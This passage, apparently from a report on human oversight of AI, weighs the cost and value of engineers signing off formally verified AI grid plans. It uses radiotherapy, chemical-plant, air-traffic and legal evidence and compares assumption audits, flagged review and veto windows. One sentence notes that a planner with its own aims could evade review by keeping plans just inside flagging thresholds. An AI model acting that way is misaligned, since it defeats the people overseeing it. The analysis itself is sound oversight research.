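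Such a study needs many reviews when defects are rare. Distinguishing a 30 per cent detection rate from a 20 per cent rate takes about 290 defective plans per group, by the usual statistical standards. If one plan in 50 is defective, each group must review 14,500 plans, which takes about 1,200 hours at five minutes each. Anthropic's design, with a single planted case per person, shows that a study of roughly this size is possible, though 290 grid engineers per group would be harder to find than software testers.

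A single session might still miss the effect. In the survey, 57 per cent of respondents said they were more willing to grant permission when they trusted the tool or its maker because of experience or reputation. The engineer has no experience with the "verified" label on the first evening, but after it has been right for 300 evenings she has good reason to believe it, so the researchers would need to test her then.

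## How much risk a human sign-off removes

An engineer who catches only a few defective plans can still be worth paying for if each one would have been very expensive. A much sharper engineer may not be, if defective plans almost never reach her. Six quantities decide the matter:

- q, the share of certified plans that are defective
- L, the loss from running a defective plan instead of the fallback plan
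- d, the reviewer's detection rate
- r, her false rejection rate
- c, the cost of one review
- D, the cost of refusing a sound plan and running the fallback plan in its place (a sum of money here, not the detection rate that D stood for in the formula for approval rates)

### When sign-off pays

Take one certified plan. There is a chance q that it is defective, in which case the engineer refuses it with probability d and saves L. On average, then, her review saves qLd. The review always costs c. There is also a chance 1 − q that the plan is sound, in which case she refuses it with probability r and wastes D. Sign-off therefore pays when

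qLd > c + (1 − q)rD

Dividing the right-hand side by qL gives the lowest detection rate at which it pays.

Here q is the share of plans that are more dangerous than their certificates indicate, or that do a kind of harm the certificates don't cover. It is separate from the bound on the certificate, because even a sound plan can overload a line by chance. The company accepted that risk when it set the limit of 1 in 10,000.

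Suppose the company runs 27 regional grids, which together need about 10,000 plans a year. Each review costs £50. The engineers refuse 2 per cent of sound plans, and each of those refusals costs £2,000 because the fallback plan uses more expensive power. The reviews then cost about £500,000 a year and the 200 or so needless refusals about £400,000, for a total of about £900,000, or £90 a plan.

| Share of certified plans that are defective | Loss from one | Expected loss per year without sign-off | Lowest detection rate that pays |
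|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (ten a year) | £1 million | £10 million | About 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 (one in ten years) | £1 million | £100,000 | None |
| 1 in 100,000 (one in ten years) | £100 million | £10 million | About 9% |

With ten defective plans a year, even mediocre reviewers save more than they cost. If the engineers catch 30 per cent, they stop three plans and save £3 million, at a cost of £900,000.

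In the second row, engineers who caught every faulty plan would save £100,000 a year, but their time alone costs £500,000. Sign-off would therefore lose money even if they never refused a sound plan.

The third row has the same threshold as the first, but the company can't find out from experience whether its engineers reach it. The chance of ten years without an accident is about 37 per cent if the engineers catch no defective plans and about 61 per cent if they catch half, so an accident-free decade is only slight evidence that they catch any. One accident wouldn't settle the question either, since even engineers who catch half of all defective plans would approve the rest.

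The company would also need about 300,000 plans without a defect to support a q below 1 in 100,000, by the rule of thumb used earlier for model errors. At 10,000 plans a year, that would take 30 years.

If qL is greater than D, the average certified plan is worse than the fallback, and the company should not run the plans. (The exact comparison is with (1 − q)D, which is almost the same when q is small.) Suppose one plan in 250 is defective and each defective plan costs £1 million. Then qL is £4,000, twice the £2,000 that a sound plan is worth. Engineers would have to catch more than about 52 per cent of the defective plans to make the rest worth running. The company would need very good evidence that they could, because it would be relying on a late-evening review to make an unsafe planner acceptable.

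By the same inequality, rubber-stamping is never worthwhile, at least as a way of catching errors. A rubber stamp has d = r, so the condition becomes r(qL − (1 − q)D) > c. Whenever the plans are worth running, the bracketed term is negative, and since c is always positive, the condition fails.

### Two checks that catch the same faults

The detection rate in the formula is for faulty plans that have already passed the verifier. If a company tests its engineers on faulty plans of every kind, the result may not match that rate.

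Suppose the AI proposes 1,000 harmful plans and the verifier stops 990 of them. An engineer working alone would stop 800 of the 1,000. If the faults she notices are unrelated to those the verifier notices, she also stops 80 per cent of the ten plans it misses, and two get through. But if 799 of her 800 are among the 990 the verifier stops, she stops only one of the ten, and nine get through. Her 80 per cent rate is consistent with her stopping any number of the ten, from none to all.

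The chance that both checks miss a fault equals the chance that the verifier misses it multiplied by the chance that the engineer misses it *given that the verifier did*. The company can use her ordinary miss rate for the second number only if her misses are independent of the verifier's.

On the grid, an engineer seems likely to miss many of the same faults as the proof, since the proof has already ruled out the plainly overloaded lines that are easiest to see. Anthropic's testers likewise did worse on the planted commands that its classifier had missed.

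Overlap can also make the reviewer more effective. An engineer who would stop only 50 of the 1,000 might stop all of the last ten if she knows where the repair crews are working and the model omits that information. When a company chooses who should sign, knowledge of facts missing from the model matters more than general skill at finding mistakes.

Radiotherapy has some data on how much layers of checking overlap. *Quality control quantification (QCQ)* examined which of the usual checks on a cancer treatment could have detected each of a set of recorded incidents. A physicist's review of the treatment plan could have detected 63 per cent, and every other check less than 50. Seven checks together could have detected 97 per cent, but adding more brought no improvement. If the extra checks had been independent, one that detects 40 per cent of incidents would have cut the undetected share from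 3 per cent to below 2. Evidently the extra checks would also have missed the incidents that the first seven missed.

Engineers have long known about this problem. Human reliability analysis is the study of how often people make mistakes in safety-critical work. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course by Kelly and Boring (2009) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, dates the first technique that allowed for dependence between operators or tasks to 1967. The commission also funded the field's best-known manual, the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* by Swain and Guttmann (1980). Estimates made for a nuclear control room would have to be applied to the grid with care, because someone who checks whether a colleague has closed the right valve can compare the valve with a written procedure, whereas the grid engineer has no list of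 the harms that the specification left out.

### How much credit a person gets in a chemical plant

Chemical companies make a similar calculation when they rely on an operator to respond to an alarm. In layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), their engineers multiply how often something goes wrong, such as a cooling pump failing, by the probability that each layer of protection fails. If the pump fails once in ten years and each of two layers fails one time in ten, they expect an accident about once in a thousand years.

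LOPA usually credits a person with very little risk reduction. The conference paper *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool for deciding whether an operator's response deserves one credit, meaning a failure probability of 0.1. The tool isn't designed to justify a second credit. Even the first depends on whether the operator has enough time to decide what to do and do it.

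IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, sets a related limit. In a set of slides, the Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), part of Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, explains that a plant's ordinary control system can only count as reducing risk by a factor of less than 10, which corresponds to a detection rate below 90 per cent. One official definition of the control system includes what the operators do. The Laboratory also criticises the standard for mentioning human factors but giving little help with including them in the analysis.

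*LOPA and Human Factors*, a paper from the consultancy Process Improvement Institute, reports that some companies give people no credit for reducing risk, partly because it is hard to measure how often people at a particular site make mistakes. By the paper's criteria, any safety layer counts only if it is independent of the event that starts the trouble and of the other layers, and is capable of stopping the accident. The company must also maintain the layer and show that it fails as rarely as claimed.

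Two of these conditions would be hard for sign-off to meet. If a program writes the engineer's summary from the same world model that the proof used, an error in the model causes both the proof and the review to fail, so the layers aren't independent. A company in the third row of the table also can't show from its records how often the review fails.

The 90 per cent figure is a convention about how much credit to claim, not a measurement. It also comes from an easier task, responding to an alarm, where the operator knows that something is wrong and usually what to do about it. An engineer signing off a plan may see nothing on the page to suggest that tonight's plan is different from the last 300. Assuming a detection rate near 90 per cent for sign-off would be very optimistic.

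### Physicists who review radiotherapy plans

Medical physicists do a job much closer to the engineer's. Before a patient has radiotherapy, software helps plan how to aim the beams so that the tumour gets a high dose and the organs around it a low one. A physicist then reviews the plan, which, like the grid plan, is long, technical and nearly always fine. But nobody has formally verified it, so physicists still see ordinary mistakes that a verifier might remove.

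In *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016) examined three years of reports of serious near misses at one institution. They found 356 that had started before the stage at which physicists review the treatment plan, and judged that the review could have detected 180 of these, about half. Of those 180, 125 reached the review, and the physicists caught 47, or 38 per cent.

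If undetectable errors reached the review as often as detectable ones, physicists caught only about 19 per cent of all the errors that reached them. This figure is the one to compare with d, because a defective plan counts as a miss whether the reviewer overlooked signs of the defect or there were none to see. *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document and checklist* similarly puts the effectiveness of a physicist's check at 60 per cent, even when the physicist performs it perfectly.

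Near-miss reports leave out errors that nobody noticed, which makes the review look more effective than it is. They may also leave out errors that a physicist fixed without filing a report, which makes it look less effective.

Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, planted 17 errors in six mock patient charts and asked eight physicists to review them as usual. The physicists caught 67 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 58 to 75). Reviewing in a group doesn't obviously help. *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes* cites a blinded study in which reviewers at weekly treatment plan meetings caught 55 per cent of simulated errors.

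The rise from 38 to 67 per cent may partly reflect how common the errors were. The charts had nearly three errors each, so a physicist who found one had good reason to look for another.

Detection rates also varied widely around the average. Physicists caught 92 per cent of the errors in which the planned dose differed from the prescribed one. None of them noticed when the plan used the wrong CT scan of the patient, although so few reviews included this error that the true detection rate could be as high as 39 per cent. A reviewer can find the dose error by comparing two numbers, but a plan built on the wrong scan may be internally consistent, as a defective certified plan is also likely to be.

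### Automated plans with the wrong inputs

Two studies looked at plans that software had produced with almost no human involvement. In one, *Development and validation of a checklist* (2022), Nealon, Court and colleagues gave eight physicists ten of these plans, five of which contained errors. Together, the physicists caught 27 of a possible 40 errors (68 per cent). Two weeks later, using a 90-item checklist on ten new plans, they caught 35 of 40 (88 per cent).

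Everyone used the checklist second, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Nealon and colleagues then assigned trainees at random to review plans with or without a shorter checklist. The trainees caught 70 per cent of the errors with it and 53 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance.

A checklist probably helps with known kinds of error. But Nealon and colleagues based both their checklist and the errors they planted on the same earlier analysis of what could go wrong. On the grid, an auditor who can write "check whether any street loses power" on a checklist can usually add it to the specification too, and then the verifier will check it every night.

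*Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) is the closest parallel to sign-off. The researchers used a system that outlines the organs and computes the whole treatment plan after someone types in the prescribed dose and a safety margin, which is a border of a few millimetres around the target that allows for patient movement. For four of 20 prostate cancer patients, they entered a margin of 3 mm all round instead of the usual 4 to 6 mm.

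The software worked correctly. Each plan met its dose targets for the margin it had been given, but the plans with the error fell short when measured against the correct margin. Nearly all of the prostate target had to receive 57 units of dose, and the median fell from 59.0 to 56.2. A certificate can likewise be valid, with every computation right, and still rest on a wrong assumption that somebody supplied.

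Five physicists reviewed all 20 plans. Most of them caught the wrong prescriptions that the researchers had also planted (Court and colleagues report 80 per cent, though their counts for the separate rounds imply somewhat less), and nobody flagged a correct one. They did much worse on the margins. Two physicists never commented on them and so missed all four errors. The other three caught all four, but wrongly flagged the margins in 37, 69 and 87 per cent of the correct cases.

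We can put these rates into the grid's formula using the first row of the table, where catching every defective plan saves £1,000 per plan reviewed.

| Physicist | Detection rate | False rejection rate | Net value per plan on the grid's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two who ignored margins | 0% | 0% | −£50 |
| The most accurate of the other three | 100% | 37% | About +£210 |
| The next | 100% | 69% | About −£430 |
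| The least accurate | 100% | 87% | About −£790 |

Only one of the five physicists would be worth having as a reviewer, even though three of them caught every error. The comparison is harsh, because a physicist who doubts a margin can ask a colleague to check it, which is far less disruptive than abandoning the treatment plan. An engineer's false alarms would also be much less disruptive if she could send a query to a specialist instead of choosing between approval and the fallback plan. The percentages are very rough because they come from only four margin errors and five physicists at one hospital.

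Court and colleagues tried to make the errors easier to spot. In half the cases, the label on the treatment target included the words "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin". The wording made no difference, possibly because nobody expected to find that information in a label. Adding a second outline for comparison didn't help either. The physicists weren't careless, since they raised plenty of other concerns about the plans. Court and colleagues conclude that hospitals can't rely on the review to catch this kind of error, and suggest default margins, alerts when somebody changes one, and automatic checks.

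### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

We have assumed so far that the grid's engineers refuse 2 per cent of sound plans, but the best evidence on people reviewing solutions they know to be safe suggests this could be far too low.

*Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?* (Hilburn, Westin and Borst, 2014) tested whether air traffic controllers would accept advice from a machine that solved problems the way they did. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) gives a full account. Sixteen experienced controllers first worked through simulated traffic in which pairs of aircraft were on course to come too close, and chose how to separate each pair, for example by turning one aircraft to the right. About two weeks later they handled the same conflicts again, in a form they didn't recognise, with suggestions from what they believed was an automated system.

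No such system existed. Half the suggestions were the controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict, and half were a colleague's different but workable one. The researchers told the controllers that every suggestion would resolve the conflict, though not always in the best way. The suggestions resemble certified plans in that respect.

The controllers rejected 43 per cent of their colleagues' solutions. They also rejected 64 of the 256 that were their own, or 25 per cent. (TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a project page about the follow-up work, has 61 instead of 64.)

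Rejecting safe solutions at these rates would be very harmful on the grid. In the first row of the table, a false rejection rate of 25 per cent raises the minimum detection rate at which sign-off is worthwhile from 9 to 55 per cent. A false rejection rate of 43 per cent raises it to 92 per cent.

However, the controllers had little reason to avoid rejecting suggestions. Rejecting one only meant solving the conflict themselves, and the researchers had encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred. The grid company could tell its engineers to refuse a plan only if they think it is harmful, not because they would have discharged the batteries in another order. That should help, but a refusal alone doesn't show which reason an engineer had, so the company would have to ask them to explain their refusals.

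People may reject their own work because they are inconsistent. In a follow-up, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn had 14 controllers and trainees solve one conflict four times. People tended to keep to a broad approach, such as passing behind the other aircraft, but some varied the details and a few changed approach altogether. Westin and colleagues also mention that some of the "own" solutions in the first experiment were averages of several attempts instead of exact copies, so the 25 per cent isn't a clean measure of how often people disagree with themselves.

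In the follow-up, however, five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 suggestions between them. In a questionnaire, two people agreed that they had accepted suggestions they disagreed with. One wrote that they had no reason to distrust the advice. So the same kind of expert, doing nearly the same task, can reject a large share of safe solutions or accept almost every suggestion.

In the first experiment, controllers accepted 75 per cent of suggestions in heavy traffic and 57 per cent in light traffic. Westin thinks they may not have fully evaluated the suggestions when short of time.

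None of these experiments included unsafe suggestions, so they give a false rejection rate but no detection rate. Most of the radiotherapy studies give only a detection rate, though Court and colleagues measured both.

### Planting defective plans

The company can measure its detection rate by mixing defective plans in with the real ones and counting how many of the defective ones the engineers refuse. Medical physicists already do something similar for training. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine recommends simulated errors for tasks in which real errors are rare, because a physicist may check several plans before meeting a serious problem (AAPM, 2024).

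How many planted plans does this take? If the engineers refuse a share d of n planted plans, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(d(1 − d)/n)

When d is near 50 per cent, a margin of 10 percentage points requires n = 0.25 × (1.96/0.1)², or about 96 plans. A margin of 5 points requires four times as many, about 384. Over a year, 96 plans would be three or four from each of the company's 27 regions.

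Fewer planted plans are enough if the company only wants to know whether its engineers' detection rate is above or below the 9 per cent threshold. If the engineers refuse four of the first ten, their rate is almost certainly above 9 per cent, since engineers with a 9 per cent rate would refuse four or more less than 1 per cent of the time. If they approve 32 in a row, their rate is very probably below 9 per cent, which would mean sign-off is losing money.

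Each planted plan needs a valid certificate. If the company plants ordinary switching mistakes, it measures something like the 80 per cent in the earlier example, when it may need the one in ten. It would be better to put the defect in the assumptions. The company could build a second world model that treats the three solar farms as independent, have the AI produce a plan and a proof against that model, and send both to the engineer with everything else unchanged.

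The company must also make sure an approved test plan never runs. After an engineer signs it, another program has to block it and replace it with a real plan that someone has also reviewed. An engineer who suspects that a second safeguard exists may take her own review less seriously.

Planting defective plans also makes defects more common. In the first row of the table, adding 96 planted plans a year to the ten real ones makes defects about ten times as common. In the third row, where a real defect turns up once in ten years, it makes them nearly a thousand times as common. The search experiments showed that people find a larger share of targets when targets are more common, so the measured catch rate will probably be higher than the rate before the test began.

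This matters less if the company never stops planting defective plans, because the engineers then always work at the higher rate and the measurement reflects their actual working conditions. The extra reviews cost only £4,800 a year, although making convincing defective plans would cost much more. Continuous planting may well be the best option for a company in the third row, since it gives the engineers practice and provides the only usable evidence about d.

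Engineers who expect traps may also refuse more sound plans. An increase in their false rejection rate, r, from 2 to 4 per cent would cost the company another £400,000 a year. This is easy to monitor because nearly all the real plans are sound, so the share of real plans that the engineers refuse is very close to r. The company could also show an engineer the same sound plan twice, a few months apart, to see how many of her refusals come from inconsistency.

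An average over 27 regions can still hide large differences between reviewers. Court's physicists detected 60 per cent of margin errors on average, but three of them caught every error and two never looked. To measure each engineer's detection rate to within 10 points, the company would need about 96 planted plans per engineer. An engineer who reviews one plan a night would then get a planted plan on more than a quarter of nights for a year.

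The mix of planted defects matters just as much. If detection rates vary by type as widely as they did for Gopan and colleagues, from zero to over 90 per cent, the company can get almost any average by choosing which defects to plant. Measuring the detection rate for each of the seven sources of harm described earlier to within 10 percentage points would take up to 672 plans, and the test would still include only defects that somebody had thought of. Once the company has thought of a defect, it can usually correct the model or the specification, so the defects that remain in real plans are likely to be ones that no test has covered.

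## What a signature does besides catching errors

Suppose the company's engineers approve all 32 defective plans that it plants. Sign-off is then very probably losing money as a way of catching errors, but the company might still want to keep it, because a signature can also authorise a plan, settle a choice between equally safe plans, hold a plan back until someone has agreed to it, and make somebody answerable. Can a signature still do any of these things when the reviewer detects nothing? Such a reviewer may understand every word of the summary but can't tell defective plans from sound ones.

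### Choosing between two safe plans

Tomorrow a crew has to repair a substation that supplies 4,000 homes in a poor district. The AI submits two plans. The cheaper one cuts power to those homes for two hours. The other keeps their power on with mobile generators and costs £40,000 more, or ten pence for each of the region's 400,000 customers. Both plans have valid certificates with the usual bound on overloads. Planned outages are an accepted part of running a grid, so neither plan is defective.

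The proof doesn't show which plan is better, because the specification has no rule for comparing a cost of ten pence to everybody with a two-hour power cut for a few people. This use of a signature is the easiest of the four to defend, because the engineer can make that judgement without being good at finding defects, as long as the summary gives the cost and the outage correctly.

It needs a different screen, though. If the AI submits only the cheaper plan, the engineer can refuse it, but then she gets the fallback plan, which may cut off the same homes. She has to see the cheaper plan next to the more expensive one. Even then, the AI has picked two plans out of thousands, and could offer her one that cuts off the poor district in the morning and another that does so in the afternoon. The company could prevent this by requiring the AI to submit the cheapest safe plan and the safe plan with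 the fewest outages.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) sorts decisions by how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision needs, meaning judgement about the particular case that no fixed rule can replace. He would leave decisions that need little discretion mainly to the algorithm, if it is trustworthy. When a decision needs a lot of discretion, he thinks people should do all or most of the deciding, however good the algorithm is. By this standard, the verifier should check line loads and a person should decide about the outage, though this doesn't settle whether that person should be an engineer on the evening shift.

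But some of Green's evidence counts against leaving approval to one person reading one page. In experiments he cites, judges, law students and laypeople who used a risk score to make simulated court decisions gave risk more weight relative to other factors. A summary that opens with a saving of £40,000 could similarly lead the engineer to give more weight to cost. People also bring their own biases. Green reports that American judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

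Engineers who each choose a plan for one evening also don't see how the outages add up. If the cheaper plan is chosen 30 times in a year, the same homes lose 60 hours of supply, although each engineer agreed to only two. The company could prevent this by adding a yearly limit on outages per district to the specification. The engineer's choice matters most where nobody has written such a rule yet.

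### Permission to run the plan

Someone with authority has to decide that the company will switch off other people's electricity, and a signature records that decision. A proof doesn't give anybody the right to do it. The signature is formally valid authorisation whether or not the engineer read the page, just as Bybit's wallet accepted the signatures of executives who had been looking at a false screen.

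Permission usually matters because the person who gives it knows roughly what she is permitting. Few people would say that a patient had consented if she signed a consent form in a language she couldn't read. Similarly, the engineer can knowingly authorise a harm, such as an outage in 4,000 homes, only if it appears on her page.

The company and its regulator can authorise all certified plans when they deploy the system, much as ARIA's go/no-go decisions would, so nobody has to renew the permission every night. A nightly signature adds authority only for plans that this authorisation doesn't cover. For example, the regulator might let the AI schedule batteries by itself but require a named official to approve planned outages. The official would then sign only on nights when the plan includes an outage.

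### A plan that waits for someone

If nobody signs, the grid runs on the fallback plan, whereas with a stop button the AI's plan would run unless somebody acted. This difference matters on a night when the engineer has fallen ill or attackers have cut off the control room, and it doesn't depend on her noticing anything about the plan. But if nobody signs on one night in 100, the company's 27 regions lose about 100 plans a year, nearly all of them sound, at a cost of about £200,000 (£2,000 each).

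The wait for the engineer's signature also gives other people time to report problems. A crew leader who finds a jammed switch at ten in the evening can phone her, and she can refuse the plan because of his report. (The company's figures would count this as a detection by the engineer, although the crew leader found the problem.) Letting any crew leader put a hold on the plan before midnight would achieve the same thing without her. So the benefit comes from the delay and from having a known person to call, and hardly at all from her reading the plan. Her signature gives her no way to stop the plan once it is running.

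### Who takes the blame

A signature puts a name on the file however skilled the reviewer is, but it is not clear that this is a benefit. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and people continue to think the technology is sound.

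One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot stopped working and the pilots had to take over. One of them kept raising the nose when he should have lowered it. American news reports focused on the pilots' errors. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

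Elish's remarks about certification apply closely to the grid. Under the certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. The autopilot on Flight 447 met that standard, so the pilots were the only part of the system left to blame. The engineer could be in the same position after her plan cuts power to the street with the home ventilator. Her signature would be the only thing on file that looked like a mistake, because the certificate was valid and the AI met its specification.

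A fuller summary could even make things worse for her, because if the page mentions the 38 customers in small type, the company can say that it told her.

Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, not legal liability. A few famous accidents can show that blame sometimes falls this way, but not how often. She also describes an exception, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain. By the time the press learned of the accidents, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already blamed the manufacturer. A blackout would be more like the air crash, since everybody would notice it at once and ask who had signed.

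She accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, because machines can't answer to society as people can. The best reply to her objection is to match the blame to the control each person had. The auditors could sign the world model, and an executive could sign the specification with its limit of 1 in 10,000. The engineer would answer for what she could know and decide, and the company would keep an exact copy of the page she saw. A reviewer who can't detect defects would then not be answerable for missing them, though she would still be answerable for choosing the cheaper plan and leaving 4,000 homes without power.

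People may take more care when their names are on a decision, but the benefit of that care would be better detection, and in this case the planted plans have already shown that the engineers detect nothing. If an engineer would be dismissed for approving a defective plan and nobody minds a refusal, she may simply refuse anything that looks odd, including many sound plans, because that is safest for her.

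### False assurance

Green is more concerned about the people who decide to use a system. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", though none of the seven defines the word. His argument runs roughly as follows:

- Policymakers allow a risky algorithm on condition that a person oversees its decisions.
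- People can't do this reliably. They accept wrong outputs, and when they override the algorithm they often make the result worse.
- The condition therefore leaves most of the risk in place.
- Officials and the public believe that it has removed the risk, so they examine the algorithm less closely.

Green adds that even effective oversight would let leaders pass responsibility down to front-line staff. Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial-recognition match, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although by his own account the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. A grid company could similarly cite the proof when its AI is criticised, then cite the engineer who approved the plan if the proof is questioned.

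Green's argument applies in full to the street with the ventilator, where the signature may be the only protection that anyone can name. The argument is weaker for the harms that the proof covers, because the certificates would still protect the lines if the company stopped asking for signatures. Green's cases, such as risk scores for defendants and facial recognition matches, had nothing like a proof behind them.

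His second premise also has exceptions. He cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, and he says that how far oversight can improve is an open empirical question. But a company whose own engineers have approved 32 planted defects in a row can conclude, for now, that their review does not catch such defects.

The company can check for false assurance by asking whether it would run the planner if nobody signed. If it would, the signature hasn't made an unacceptable system look acceptable. The signature does harm if the company wouldn't run the planner without it and the engineers catch no defects. In the earlier case where one plan in 250 was defective, running the plans would lose the company about £2,000 a plan compared with the fallback, or £20 million a year.

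Green wants an agency to justify in writing its use of an algorithm, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get approval from the public or a democratically accountable body before using it. The results of the planted plans are the kind of evidence he has in mind. He doesn't conclude that governments should let algorithms run without people.

### Approval before consequential actions

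Official guidance is moving away from approval of every step. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries took part in a consensus report from an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026. They accept that people can't approve each action as AI agents take on longer tasks. They recommend human decisions at defined points, which operators should choose by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. They describe how agents on several large platforms already pause before a consequential action, give a person structured information, and continue only after an explicit, recorded decision. They also report that AI companies themselves have warned about approval fatigue.

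On the grid, a planned outage would be a natural point for such a decision, but the order in which batteries discharge would not. Under the report's proposal, operators could also relax the approvals once an agent has proved reliable. This is harder to apply to certified plans, because when defects are very rare, even years without an accident are weak evidence of reliability.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

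Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires developers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, amended text). This oversight should reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the Act's other safeguards have been applied. These remaining risks resemble the ones that remain after a plan has been formally verified.

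Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output. Its closest requirement is for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule has exceptions, for instance in policing and border control.

The grid company doesn't have to comply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments have postponed them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The new date for critical infrastructure, including electricity supply, is 2 December 2027, according to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*.

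The company may not have to comply even then. An AI system in this sector counts as high-risk only if its maker intends it as a "safety component", and the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* interprets the Commission's draft guidelines as setting a narrow test. The company could argue that its AI only schedules switches and batteries, while other equipment keeps the grid safe.

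### Signing a plan she can't follow

If the planner counts as high-risk, Article 14 requires it to enable an overseer to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". When the engineer can't follow the planner's plans, a signature meets some of these requirements much better than others.

| What the overseer must be able to do | The engineer who signs without following the plan |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Partly. She can learn what the proof covers, but may not recognise an anomaly in a plan |
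| Remain aware of automation bias | Yes, if the company trains and reminds her |
| Interpret the output correctly | No, unless an accurate summary is enough |
| Decide not to use the output, or override it | Yes. She can refuse the plan |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Not by signing. She needs a way to stop the plan during the day |

So a signature alone would probably not be enough. The requirement about automation bias is easy to meet but may achieve little, because it concerns only awareness of the bias. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to check the machine.

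Interpretation is the hardest requirement to meet. The company could argue that nobody can read several thousand commands, and that Article 14 allows for this by considering the interpretation tools available. A regulator might well accept a faithful summary of who loses power and when, but probably not a page with only a bound, a note that the certificate is valid and an approve button, because that page gives the reader almost no information about what the plan will do.

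Article 14 is also about what the system enables people to do, so a company could meet it with a well-designed screen and a trained engineer who one night signs without reading. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that it is still hard to set clear standards for effective oversight, or for how well an overseer must understand a system's limitations.

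Data-protection law hints at how regulators might respond. Green quotes guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office that a decision can still count as solely automated when a human has "rubberstamped" it. Some of the guidance he reviews also treats very frequent agreement with the algorithm as a sign of rubberstamping. That would be a poor test for certified plans, since even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

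## Where in the process a human decision helps most

Having an engineer sign every evening is one way to use human judgement. The company could instead have specialists audit the world model and specification, and let certified plans run without a signature. It could also ask for signatures only on unusual plans, let each plan run at midnight unless somebody objects, or replace the engineer with a second program.

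The table compares these options for the company with 27 regions and 10,000 plans a year. The assumptions are that the model or specification changes 20 times a year and that 500 plans a year are unusual enough to flag.

| Arrangement | Sources of harm it can reach | Human decisions a year | How it degrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption audit, no sign-off | Wrong model, omissions, conflicts between plans, bias in the choice of plans | 20 large ones | The grid changes and the model doesn't |
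| Sign-off on every plan | Stale data, omissions that show on the page, model errors the engineer happens to know about | 10,000 | Habit and the rarity of defects reduce scrutiny |
| Sign-off on flagged plans | The same, but only in flagged plans | 500 | Exemptions accumulate |
| Veto during a delay | The same as full sign-off, plus conflicts that a neighbouring region notices | None required | People stop looking and nobody finds out |
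| Second automated check | Wrong model, stale data, checker bugs, misread commands, overloaded shared links | Only disagreements | The two checks come to share data |

### Auditing the assumptions

If each of the 20 yearly audits costs £10,000 and a defective plan costs £1 million, the audits pay for themselves by preventing one defective plan every five years. With ten defective plans a year, the audits break even if they prevent 2 per cent of them, whereas sign-off on every plan has to catch about 9 per cent. If a wrong line rating causes four of the ten, correcting that rating prevents all four.

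But a mistake in an audit also affects every later plan. If the auditors tighten a limit unnecessarily and this adds £50 to the cost of each plan, the company loses £500,000 a year, more than its engineers' needless refusals cost.

An audit in March also can't reveal that a switch has jammed tonight. A damaged line can make the audited model wrong even if nobody edits it, so the company has to repeat the audit when either the grid or the model changes.

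### Signing only the unusual plans

The company could flag plans that are irreversible, novel or near the edge of the world model. A plan might count as irreversible if it cuts off somebody who depends on medical equipment, novel if it uses a combination of switches that no earlier plan has used, and near the edge if it relies on a demand forecast outside the range of the modellers' data.

Suppose six of the ten defective plans are among the 500 flagged ones. If the engineers review only flagged plans, defects are 12 times as common among the plans they see as when they review everything, and they can spend much longer on each plan. At £500 a review, and with the usual 2 per cent of sound plans refused, this costs about £270,000 a year. If the engineers catch half of the six defective plans, they stop three. Reviewing every plan and catching 30 per cent of the defective ones also stops three,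 but costs £900,000.

How much human review helps depends on which plans are flagged. If the flags pick out only two of the ten defective plans, even a perfect reviewer can stop only those two. The plan affected by the bank of cloud over three solar farms would probably go unflagged, because the plan is ordinary and the forecast is within the usual range. The error is in the middle of the model, where the modellers felt most confident. A planner with aims of its own could also avoid review by keeping its plans just inside every threshold.

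### Letting a plan run unless somebody objects

The AI could publish the next day's plan at four in the afternoon and let it run at midnight unless somebody vetoes it. Crew leaders, hospitals and neighbouring regions could all look at it. If ten people each have an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing a problem, at least one will notice it about 40 per cent of the time. But each may leave the checking to the others. If the company required a signature every night instead, it would at least know when nobody had signed.

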